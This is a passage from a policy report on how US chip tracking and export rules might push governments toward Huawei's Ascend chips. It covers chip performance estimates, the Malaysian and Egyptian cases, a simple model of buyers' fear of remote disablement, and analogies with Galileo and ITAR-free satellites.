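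The shortage makes it hard for African buyers to refuse Nvidia's terms, but they may not have to accept every one. No African government is known to have asked for an exemption or a privacy guarantee and been refused. Some useful AI also doesn't need advanced chips. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends cheap "small AI" tools that work over text messages and basic phones, and warns against deeper dependence on any single supplier. A farming service of this kind might run on a few GPUs or none, so its operators would have much more choice of hardware than a company training a large model.

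African commentators have also begun to discuss dependence on a single supplier. During a board investigation at Nvidia in November 2026, Whitehead (2026) drew attention to the continent's reliance on the company in *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa's AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier*. This concern is more about supply than kill switches, and buying from a second American chipmaker would partly address it.

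## Chinese and domestic chips as alternatives

In late 2026, the Chinese company Huawei is the only realistic supplier for a government that wants AI chips free of American tracking. Its Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's, it makes far fewer of them, and almost all of them stay in China. Malaysia has made the best-documented attempt to build a national project on Ascend chips, but the attempt has not yet led to a contract.

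### The Ascend line

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR suits the first stage of running a language model, processing the prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and suits generating the answer. Huawei still makes the older 910C.

By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 950 chip performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI's production totals also imply that Huawei's 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, more than the 950 that succeeded it. Huawei shrank the processor in the 950, probably so that Chinese factories could make it with fewer defects.

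The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, or figures that follow from them.

| Chip | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth | Price | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 3.4 | 8 terabytes a second | About $40,000 | 5.9 million Nvidia AI chips of all kinds |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4 terabytes a second | About $20,000, an assumption | 320,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 terabytes a second | No firm figure | 750,000 |
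| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 3.2 terabytes a second | No firm figure | 430,000 |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates the 950PR higher, placing it between the H100 and the faster H200. Number formats may explain the difference. A 950 handles 4-bit numbers about as fast as an H100 handles 8-bit ones, so a model that works well in 4 bits might run at a similar speed on either chip. In 8-bit work, the 950 is only half as fast as an H100. Either way, the gap with Nvidia's newest products is growing. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that it could reach 17 times by 2027.

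At $20,000, a 950DT would offer less than a third as much computing per dollar as a B300, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Reading from memory is often the slow step when a model writes an answer, so Huawei's chips are a better buy for running models than for training them. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent because components were scarce. If $20,000 was the old price, the chip now costs $32,000 and offers less memory bandwidth per dollar than a B300.

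Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. According to Tom's Hardware, the Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one. Even if it did twice the work, it would use about twice the electricity for each calculation. A Gulf state with cheap energy could supply the extra electricity more easily than Egypt, which is short of power. Huawei launched a larger system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, in September, and plans new chips for 2028 and 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

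Programs written for Nvidia's CUDA toolkit also need changes before they run on CANN, Huawei's equivalent, which is less mature and leaves more of the chip idle. Even DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, trains its models largely on Nvidia chips and uses Chinese ones mostly to run them. But a ministry that only wants to run a published model may find that somebody has already adapted it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) described strong open-weight models running on Chinese chips. Switching would be much harder for a university with years of its own CUDA code.

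### Other Chinese chips and home-grown designs

Huawei has several smaller Chinese competitors, including Beijing-based Cambricon. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*, Chinese chips compete seriously with Nvidia's in running models, but not in training them. Fewer figures are available for these smaller companies' prices and output than for Huawei's, and no foreign government is known to have ordered their chips in large numbers. American controls have also cut them off from the latest foreign memory, so they could not easily fill a large order from abroad.

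Domestically designed chips are further off than Chinese ones. India wants its own GPU by about 2030, and Brazil is working with Spain on open chip designs, but neither has an AI chip that could replace Nvidia's today. A ministry that buys "domestic" hardware for use in 2027 will mostly get foreign chips in locally assembled servers.

### Why few Ascend chips leave China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together, those chips would provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Feith cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent from the Institute for Progress, which compares Huawei with all American production rather than Nvidia alone.

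BIS estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, as Zafar reported at the time in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. That estimate now looks far too low. Stocks of foreign parts may account for much of the difference. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

Memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. US export controls keep Huawei from getting the latest HBM, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is only beginning to produce its own in quantity. Huawei has therefore used older Samsung memory from its stockpile in the 910C and a slower, more plentiful kind in the 950PR. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used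 only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The processors are also a problem. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half the year's estimated production of that version. Huawei could not supply a buyer like the UAE, whose preliminary agreement with Washington allows up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. If those were B300s, they would provide 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about twice Huawei's total output in 2026.

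Huawei could fill a small order more easily than a large one. Two thousand chips are little more than a thousandth of its output, and it has a political reason to find them because Beijing backs a campaign to export Chinese AI technology. In August 2026, Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips to the Egyptian government (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). The Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية reports in *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* that 1,408 of them would be 950s for a cloud to train AI models, and that the data centres would serve military, surveillance and other government users. The US State Department began putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. No winner is known.

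Nobody has published a reliable count of exported Ascend chips, and no large delivery to a foreign government is known. Huawei has no confirmed sale in the Gulf, and work on its Brazilian supercomputer is not expected to start until July 2027. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported no firm plan for Huawei's other data centres in Latin America.

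### The American warning about Ascend

On 13 May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law (*Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, 2025). US export law covers some foreign products if their makers used American software or machinery. BIS considers it very likely that Chinese chip companies did, and that Huawei therefore needed a US licence to send its designs to a factory and to receive the finished chips. If Huawei had no such licence, the chips are the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10, part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service a product while knowing of such a violation.

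The BIS guidance made it hard for any buyer to claim ignorance, because here too, being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowledge. BIS had used the same method in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of US controls, putting any company that serviced them on notice.

The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. It does not list the later 950, but that chip's TPP of 8,000 is well above the 4,800 at which the main US chip controls begin, so the warning presumably covers it too. Possible penalties include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. For a state-owned cloud company, losing access to American technology could be worse than a fine.

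Commerce soon softened its public wording, but the guidance still addresses companies abroad, and BIS officials have read it broadly in talks with industry. Lichtenbaum (2025) writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the officials would treat a software update as servicing an Ascend chip if the software supports the chip. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, finds the legal basis for this reading unclear. Even so, an American software company might refuse to support a ministry's Huawei machines to be safe. Lim (2025) writes in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips* that China has threatened legal consequences for anyone who helps carry out the US measures. A multinational company could therefore face legal trouble whether or not it follows the guidance.

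BIS is not known to have punished a foreign user of Ascend chips. In July, Kessler (2026) gave Congress a list of landmark cases in *FY27 BIS Budget*, all involving technology that companies had exported illegally, such as chipmaking equipment and design software. Because the list covered only landmark cases, it does not rule out a smaller or unpublished one. BIS had only 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wanted 65. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no government had yet openly defied the guidance.

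### Malaysia's two attempts

Malaysia is outside the regions covered so far, but it also imports its advanced AI chips and needs good relations with both Washington and Beijing. On 19 May 2025, six days after the American warning, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said Malaysia would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale", with a target of 3,000 units by 2026.

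A Malaysian company, Skyvast, led the project with Huawei and Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing firm. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports that $60 million of the budget was for GPUs, which works out to $20,000 each. Teo said the first cloud ran on only eight Ascend GPUs, according to Developing Telecoms.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, reacted immediately, writing on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". The day after the speech, Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, which is hard to reconcile with the eight GPUs unless another company supplied them. On 21 May the trade ministry denied that the government had developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. It promised to comply with export controls but reaffirmed Malaysia's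 "sovereign right" to make its own policies, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reports that American officials were already pressing Malaysia to stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and were drafting new controls on countries they suspected of allowing it. Oracle and other American companies were also planning very large data centres in Malaysia that depended on Nvidia chips. The government therefore had much more to lose than 3,000 Huawei processors, though there is no public evidence that Washington made a specific threat over the Skyvast project.

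Malaysia returned to the idea in September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said the government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over national data. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* names Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, as the project's manager. The government was considering the 910C, a chip named in the American guidance. In a longer version of the Bloomberg story, Сизов's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said the government saw the choice as purely commercial.

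Reports said Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Brazil may have done so first, since it had announced its Huawei supercomputer a month earlier, though without naming the chip.

In November BIS put Malaysia on the list of countries with a higher risk of diversion. The telecoms journalist John Tanner writes in *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA* that Nvidia also reportedly told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping its chips to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries. If the halt lasts, Malaysia could turn to Huawei simply because it cannot get anything else.

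For now the Malaysian government is helping to enforce the American rules. It has told the operators of 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with Megaspeed companies that Washington has blacklisted. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament he had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers in Malaysia because "we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) explains that Malaysia could use the list to follow shipments in a public register. So Johari was asking for more tracking, some of it by his own officials. The same day the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing or making chips in Malaysia.

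### What a Chinese supplier could control

A state that replaced Nvidia with Huawei would depend on Huawei for drivers, firmware and technical help. If Huawei withheld updates, the chips would keep running, but they would miss security fixes and might not support newer models. Huawei said in 2025 that it would publish the source code of CANN, which should let outside engineers maintain part of the software, though they would still need Huawei for the chips' firmware.

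Spare parts could be a bigger problem. The 910C relies on a stock of foreign memory that is running out, so replacements may be hard to find even if Huawei wants to help. If 5 per cent of the chips in a 3,000-chip cluster failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 430 would have failed after three years. Malaysia would need to settle how it would get replacements before signing a contract for the 910C.

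Huawei could close the accounts of customers who rent from its cloud, and it might also be able to switch off servers that customers own. Servers normally contain a small management computer that lets an administrator switch them off over a network. Huawei could in principle do the same if it kept the passwords for remote maintenance. An owner can prevent this by changing the passwords and keeping the management network off the internet.

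The Chinese government could also pressure Huawei. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and in 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth minerals during its trade dispute with Washington. A state in a dispute with China could therefore lose updates and parts, much as it could in a dispute with the United States.

It is not publicly known whether Ascend chips can report their location or shut down on command. The teardown of the 910C showed who made its parts, but it could not show everything the firmware does. Huawei installed Wi-Fi cards for remote fault-finding in Lahore's surveillance system, which is a reason to ask whether Ascend servers contain anything similar but does not prove that they do.

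A buyer could test whether Ascend chips need regular permission from Huawei by running a cluster for several months with no outside connection. If they did, they would probably slow down or stop. This test would not find a hidden function that waited for a particular command, and a later firmware update could add one. A government could also have specialists take a chip apart. This should not lead to a US penalty, because the American guidance exempts anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse or evaluate it.

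### What a buyer would escape

A data centre that used only Chinese chips would avoid most of the American controls in practice, though not all of them in law.

| Control | Effect on a data centre with only Chinese chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | None |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | Unlikely to apply; Washington could not make Huawei run them |
| Remote access rule | Hard to enforce, since there are no American chips to withhold; BIS still regards Ascend chips as subject to US law |
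| A future US operating licence | None; Huawei or Beijing could introduce its own |
| US guidance on Ascend chips | Applies, with possible penalties for the user |
| Checks under an international AI agreement | Depends on whether China and the host state join |

Most buyers would keep some American chips, and American rules would still apply to those. Brazil, for example, will have to satisfy BIS about its planned Nvidia machine regardless of what it installs with Huawei.

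Foreign governments could move very little computing power out of reach this way. If Egypt accepted Huawei's bid, and Brazil and Malaysia spent their entire Huawei budgets ($251 million and $494 million) on chips at $20,000 each, the three countries would get about 39,000 chips. Even if each chip were worth 0.8 of an H100, the total would be about 31,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.2 per cent of the world's stock. This is a rough upper limit, and the true figure would be lower because part of the money must pay for buildings, networking and power.

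Location checks miss much more computing power for other reasons. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers only a small share of the company's chips, and China holds both smuggled Nvidia chips and nearly all the chips that Huawei makes.

### Export enforcement and safety controls

Escaping American export enforcement is different from escaping controls on dangerous AI. BIS can use a location check to confirm that a chip is not in China, but not to determine whether the model running on it is safe. A company could train a dangerous model on tracked Nvidia chips in an approved building, and a tax office could use untracked Ascend chips only for tax records.

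The two kinds of control could overlap in a future international agreement, such as one limiting the largest training runs. Inspectors would need to know where the big clusters were and perhaps what they were computing. American tracking could supply some of this information for Nvidia chips. For Ascend chips, inspectors would need to get Huawei's cooperation or count servers and measure electricity use. Huawei's systems draw so much power that a large one would be hard to hide.

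China would have to take part for such an agreement to work, because nearly all Ascend chips are there. China could then require Huawei to build checks into exported chips as well. Countries that signed would have the same duties whichever chips they bought.

Size matters too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The time a cluster needs to reach that number is:

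time = 10²⁶ / (number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved)

An Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Running at 35 per cent of peak speed, the 1,408 chips offered to Egypt for training would need more than six years to complete a training run of about 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 25,000 would need a little over four months. The Egyptian cloud would therefore be too small to matter for an agreement about the largest models, but a few sales on the scale of Malaysia's budget could create clusters that inspectors would want to check.

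Much smaller clusters can run a powerful open-weight model. If a ministry runs one on its own machines, nobody outside can watch for misuse or block a user, whether the chips are tracked Nvidia chips or Huawei's.

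## Whether fear of disablement changes what states buy

Industry groups in Washington predict that tracking will cost American companies sales abroad. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) argued this in his DQIndia article.

The claim is that a state able to buy American chips on acceptable terms buys other chips because it fears that a foreign authority could track or stop the American ones. Without that fear, it would have bought American chips at the same prices and delivery dates. Tracking cannot stop a chip, so it adds to the fear of disablement only if buyers see a location check as a step towards a kill switch.

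### Other reasons to buy elsewhere

A state may also avoid American chips for reasons unrelated to this fear, and each reason should produce a different pattern of behaviour.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to see | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of foreign control | The buyer turns down American chips it could have had, pays more or accepts slower chips, and asks the new supplier for guarantees too | Brazil, in part |
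| Refusal or delay of US licences | The buyer switches after a refusal and returns once Washington approves | Pakistan, if it bought Chinese AI chips |
| Price | A discount on American chips wins the buyer back | Malaysia, by one account of its reasons |
| Supplier finance | The loan and the equipment come together, and projects the buyer pays for itself use other suppliers | Senegal's data centre, though not for AI chips |
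| Existing Chinese networks | Orders come mainly from places where Huawei already runs the cloud or telecoms network | Huawei's hopes for its Latin American data centres |
| Industrial policy | The buyer asks every supplier for local assembly, training or shared designs | Brazil's tender |

Brazil appears twice because one purchase can have several causes. Fear of disablement is hardest to separate from worry about export licences. A government that expects the United States to block its next order has a reason to avoid American chips even if nobody can switch off the ones it owns.

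*Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a 2026 paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, calls American AI technology the best available but access to it unreliable. It cites the tiered licensing system that Washington announced in January 2025 and dropped four months later. The paper still rules out Huawei's Ascend chips on security grounds. It recommends that India fund open-source software that would let programs run on any company's chips. So a worried buyer may keep ordering from Nvidia and spend a little on software that would make it easier to change supplier later.

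While the tiers were formally in force, Harithas (2025) expected middle-tier countries to try to join the top tier before turning to China. The Gulf states' later concessions fit that forecast.

### A simple purchase model

Suppose a government can buy an American system for 1 or an equally good alternative for k. Each year, someone abroad disables the American system with probability p. The government will use the system for n years, and losing it would cost m times the purchase price, including interrupted services and a replacement.

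The chance of getting through all n years without trouble is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a disablement is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If nobody can disable the alternative, switching pays when:

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] · m > k − 1

The left side is the expected loss from disablement, and the right side is the extra price of avoiding it. Suppose a system will run for five years and losing it would cost three times its price. If p is 1 per cent a year, the chance of disablement over five years is 4.9 per cent, and the government should pay a premium of up to about 15 per cent. If p is 5 per cent a year, the chance is 22.6 per cent and the maximum premium is about 68 per cent. On a $100 million system, those premiums are about $15 million and $68 million.

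These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. If Nvidia's GPUs have no kill switch, as the company says, p is close to zero for chips now on sale. But a ministry that distrusts Nvidia's assurance may assume a higher p when deciding what to buy. The model also overstates the damage from later losses, because it counts a loss in the fifth year the same as one in the first, even though older chips are worth less.

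Alternative chips rarely offer equal value. Computing power costs about 3.4 times as much per unit on Huawei's 950DT as on Nvidia's B300, according to the Epoch AI estimates used for the Ascend comparison, so k is 3.4 for a buyer who mainly wants to train models. With the same five years and threefold loss, that buyer would have to expect at least a 28 per cent chance of disablement every year for switching to be worthwhile.

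The result is very different for a buyer who mainly wants to run models, because that often depends more on memory bandwidth. At the assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT, bandwidth costs the same from either company, so k is 1 and even a slight fear of disablement would lead the buyer to prefer Huawei. If the chip now costs $32,000, k is 1.6 and the buyer would prefer Huawei only if they put the yearly risk of disablement above about 4.4 per cent. These sums leave out the costs of electricity and of changing software, both of which favour Nvidia. Even so, fear is much more likely to change purchases for running models than for training them.

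### What changes the answer

The next table starts from a yearly risk of 5 per cent and changes one input at a time. All the inputs are again illustrative.

| Change to the example | Highest premium worth paying |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| The alternative carries a 3% yearly risk of its own | 25% |
| The alternative carries the same 5% risk | 0% |
| A backup costing a tenth of the system cuts the loss from 3 to 1 | 33% |
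| The alternative arrives late, and the delay costs half the system's price | 18% |

The risk from the alternative supplier matters most. A government that trusts neither Washington nor Beijing gains little by paying extra to switch from one to the other. If the alternative supplier carries a risk q, the left side of the formula becomes [(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ] · m, which is zero when the two risks are equal.

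A backup weakens the case for switching because it protects the services that matter most. A tax office could keep a few older machines able to run its essential programs and choose the rest of its computers on price. Splitting an order between suppliers can offer similar protection. Suppose half the machines would be enough for essential services, so that losing the American half would cost 0.5 instead of 3. Buying half from each supplier would then be worthwhile even if the alternative cost 113 per cent more, whereas a complete switch would be justified only up to 68 per cent more. Brazil's decision to buy from both countries makes sense on this reasoning, though the calculation leaves out the cost of running two kinds of software.

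Limited supply restricts how much fear of disablement can change what states buy. If Huawei can fill only a tenth of an order, a state can shift at most a tenth of it to Huawei, however high a premium it is willing to pay. A sensible buyer would run its most sensitive work on those chips.

Tracking could also make American chips more attractive. Suppose it shortened the wait for a licence from a year to three months, and each year of waiting cost the buyer 40 per cent of the system's price. The shorter wait would save the buyer 30 per cent of the price. If tracking also raised the buyer's estimate of the disablement risk from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the expected loss would rise by about 14 per cent of the price, so American chips would still be more attractive. The added loss would exceed the saving if the buyer put the risk above about 3 per cent a year.

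Faster approval helps only buyers who need licences, as they do in Egypt, most of the Gulf and, since BIS's rule of November 2026, Brazil. An Indian company already imports chips without a licence, so it gains nothing from faster approval. If tracking deters anyone, it should therefore first deter buyers in countries that face light export controls.

### Galileo and NavIC

Europe paid heavily for its own satellite navigation system to avoid depending on GPS, which was free but run by the US military. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. In *Galileo*, its 1999 proposal for a European system, the European Commission warned of "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if Europe did not control the navigation on which safety depended. Another Commission paper said civilian users could lose GPS in a crisis, according to Times Higher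 Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure*.

Besides fearing the loss of the signal, the Commission wanted jobs for Europe and worried that Washington might one day charge for GPS. But the European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason. Soon after the Galileo proposal, the United States stopped degrading the civilian signal, which Larsen (2000), in *Legal Issues Relating to Civilian and Military Dual Uses of GNSS*, thought would calm the controversy. Europe built Galileo anyway, perhaps because the United States still controlled the GPS satellites.

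Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, seventeen years after the European Commission proposed it. In the meantime, Europe built EGNOS, which makes GPS more accurate and warns users of faults. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* calls EGNOS "a patch, not a solution", because it stops working if GPS does.

India has had a harder time with its own satellite navigation system, NavIC. ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) traces the system to the 1999 Kargil war, when the United States refused to help India locate Pakistani troops with GPS. India launched the first NavIC satellite in 2013 and declared the system operational in 2018. The Space Review reported that an atomic clock failure in March 2026 left three working satellites, one fewer than a position fix needs. In July a minister told parliament that NavIC could not provide positions on its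 own, though the government said users were not at risk because their devices also receive GPS and other signals (Business Today's *Only three satellites left active* (2026)).

These cases are good evidence that fear of foreign control can lead governments to fund alternatives, but not that it makes users abandon the foreign system, since Europeans and Indians kept using GPS. A phone can receive several navigation systems at almost no extra cost, whereas a program written for Nvidia's chips must be adapted before it runs on Huawei's.

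Designing a chip costs less than launching a satellite constellation. Neil Kinnock, then Europe's transport commissioner, expected Galileo to cost 15 countries less than €3 billion over ten years, according to FlightGlobal. The real cost was far higher. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the cost of designing one leading AI chip at $500 million to $700 million. The upper figure is more than half the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, but a large state could afford it.

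Manufacturing is the main obstacle. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion on its six factories in Arizona, and even an experienced company needs two to four years to build one. A state would also have to pay for a new chip design every few years to keep up with Nvidia. India and Europe needed nearly two decades to develop satellite navigation. On a similar timeline, a state that begins a chip programme because of Fleet Intelligence is unlikely to have a competitive, domestically made chip before the 2040s. It could have a slower chip much sooner by using a foreign factory.

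### "ITAR-free" satellites

Satellite exports are a closer match, because buyers could choose between American products and similar foreign ones. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). From 2002 the French company Alcatel advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no parts covered by those rules.

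Some satellite buyers did leave American suppliers because of export rules. The 2006 Space Review essay *The effects of export control on the space industry* says that the Arab operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium in 2003 instead of from its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, because it feared the rules would delay delivery. Telesat of Canada switched one order because it was tired of the paperwork. The essay also attributes Nigeria's and Venezuela's purchases of Chinese satellites to fear of American export policy, but it cites no statement from either government. Chinese financing could also explain those sales.

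Arabsat and Telesat worried about licensing delays, not about Washington switching off a satellite in orbit, so their decisions are better evidence that slow licensing affects purchases than that fear of disablement does. These cases would be an argument for tracking if it sped up approvals, but against it if it only added paperwork.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The 2006 essay reports a fall in the American share of satellite manufacturing from 83 to 50 per cent. Issue Number One (2012), a journalism site at the City University of New York, cites an industry association's figures, which show the share falling from 75 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005 and $20.8 billion in lost revenue a year. An official survey of 202 companies found $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 in total. That averages about $0.59 billion a year, roughly one thirty-fifth of the association's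 yearly figure.

*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a CSIS commentary, argues that even the official studies overstated the effect. They compared the American share of 63 per cent in 1996 to 1998 with 41 per cent in 2002 to 2005, but the telecoms boom collapsed over the same period. The figures also count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order, so some of the early fall came from decisions made before the rules changed. By 2013 the American share had reached 69 per cent with the rules still in force, although in 2011 William Reinsch, a prominent trade lobbyist, had described the loss as "market share that is permanently lost" (Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011)).

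The market for ITAR-free satellites was also small. The head of Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, put it at about one satellite and one payload a year in Satellite Today's *Thales CEO Seznec* (2011). Most of the demand came from customers who wanted to launch on Chinese rockets or sell in China, which American law forbade. Because these customers were avoiding a ban, they were more like a state refused a licence than a state that fears a kill switch.

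The label was also wrong. SpaceNews reported that Thales Alenia dropped it after learning that American suppliers had misclassified their parts since about 2000. Buyers of Ascend chips face a similar legal risk.

For now, American chipmakers should lose fewer sales than American satellite makers did. In 2002 European companies could offer a comparable satellite and had the capacity to build it. Huawei cannot offer a comparable chip for training, and it sells nearly all its chips within China. If Chinese companies catch up in the 2030s, the satellite case will become more relevant, because American companies could then lose orders over a rule that buyers merely dislike.

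### Who predicts what about sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the Chip Security Act. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) says that hurried requirements risk "undermining global trust" in American chips. The association has a direct interest, because its members would pay for tracking and might lose customers. It also called the required mechanisms "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia was privately telling Representative Foster that they could be built (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). That contradiction is a reason to ask for evidence behind the association's sales forecast too.

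The association had already made much the same forecast about the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American customers priority for scarce chips but had nothing to do with tracking. In a letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) warned that foreign customers would turn to competitors because of "the perceived unreliability of U.S. supply". If both warnings are right, unreliable supply causes lost sales even without tracking, and any study of tracking would have to separate the two effects.

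Flynn repeated ITI's warning to the Senate in June 2026. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn 2026) cites a European Union proposal to examine how far Europe relies on foreign cloud services. Fear of an American "kill switch" prompted the proposal. This is evidence of fear among wealthy customers, but it concerns cloud companies, which can already lock a customer out, and Europeans were worried before Congress had passed any tracking law.

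CSIS compares AI chips to the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying. It cites concern about American control through the aircraft's software, but also rising costs and a wish for autonomy. It is unclear how much each reason mattered, so the F-35 case cannot be used to predict chip sales.

Supporters of tracking expect sales to rise. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* argues that officials who cannot track chips must either tolerate smuggling or restrict exports to whole regions, and that such broad restrictions push countries towards China. In June 2026 six companies told Congress that verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to an NBC News report quoted on Slashdot. The six sell tracking technology, so they would profit from a legal requirement to use it whether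 or not Nvidia sold more chips. The Center for AI Safety has no product to sell, but it campaigns for controls on advanced AI, and its argument contains no sales figures.

Both camps therefore agree that buyers dislike an unreliable supplier, but they disagree about whether tracking would make American supply more or less reliable. That depends on what BIS does with the results. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed for the defence bill, would have the Commerce Department recommend easier export rules for countries whose chips carry security mechanisms. Like the findings in the bill's earlier draft, the recommendation would not bind BIS.

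The large figures in this debate often don't measure how fear of disablement affects what states buy. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours technology exports, models the effect of American chipmakers losing access to China. The modelled initial loss is $77 billion in sales, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*. That estimate assumes a complete ban on sales to the largest foreign market, so it doesn't show whether Brazil or Kenya would reject a tracked chip.

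Losing a customer may also cost Nvidia very little at present. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes a shortage in which another buyer would take any chip a foreign government turned down. CNAS supports location verification and so may not be neutral, but Nvidia's own conduct supports this account. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. Once the shortage ends, however, a country that has trained its engineers on Huawei's software may not come back, and Nvidia would then lose sales years after that country first bought from Huawei.

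### How to measure the effect

Nobody can yet have measured how compulsory tracking affects orders, because Nvidia's requirement is too new and the Chip Security Act is not law. Jensen Huang could have predicted lost sales when he testified three days after Nvidia announced the requirement. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) instead promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way to stop smuggling and does not mention customers leaving over it. He was under heavy political pressure, so he may have kept doubts to himself.

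Nvidia's tracking requirement covers foreign neoclouds but apparently not ministries that run GPUs only for their own staff, so researchers could compare the two. If tracking drives buyers away, neoclouds' demand for Nvidia chips should fall relative to that of such ministries in the same country. Researchers would have to count requests for chips, not deliveries, because Nvidia can sell everything it makes. They would also need to check whether the neoclouds moved to Huawei or to AMD. A move to AMD would suggest dislike of Nvidia's software rather than fear of US orders, since AMD's chips are just as subject to those orders.

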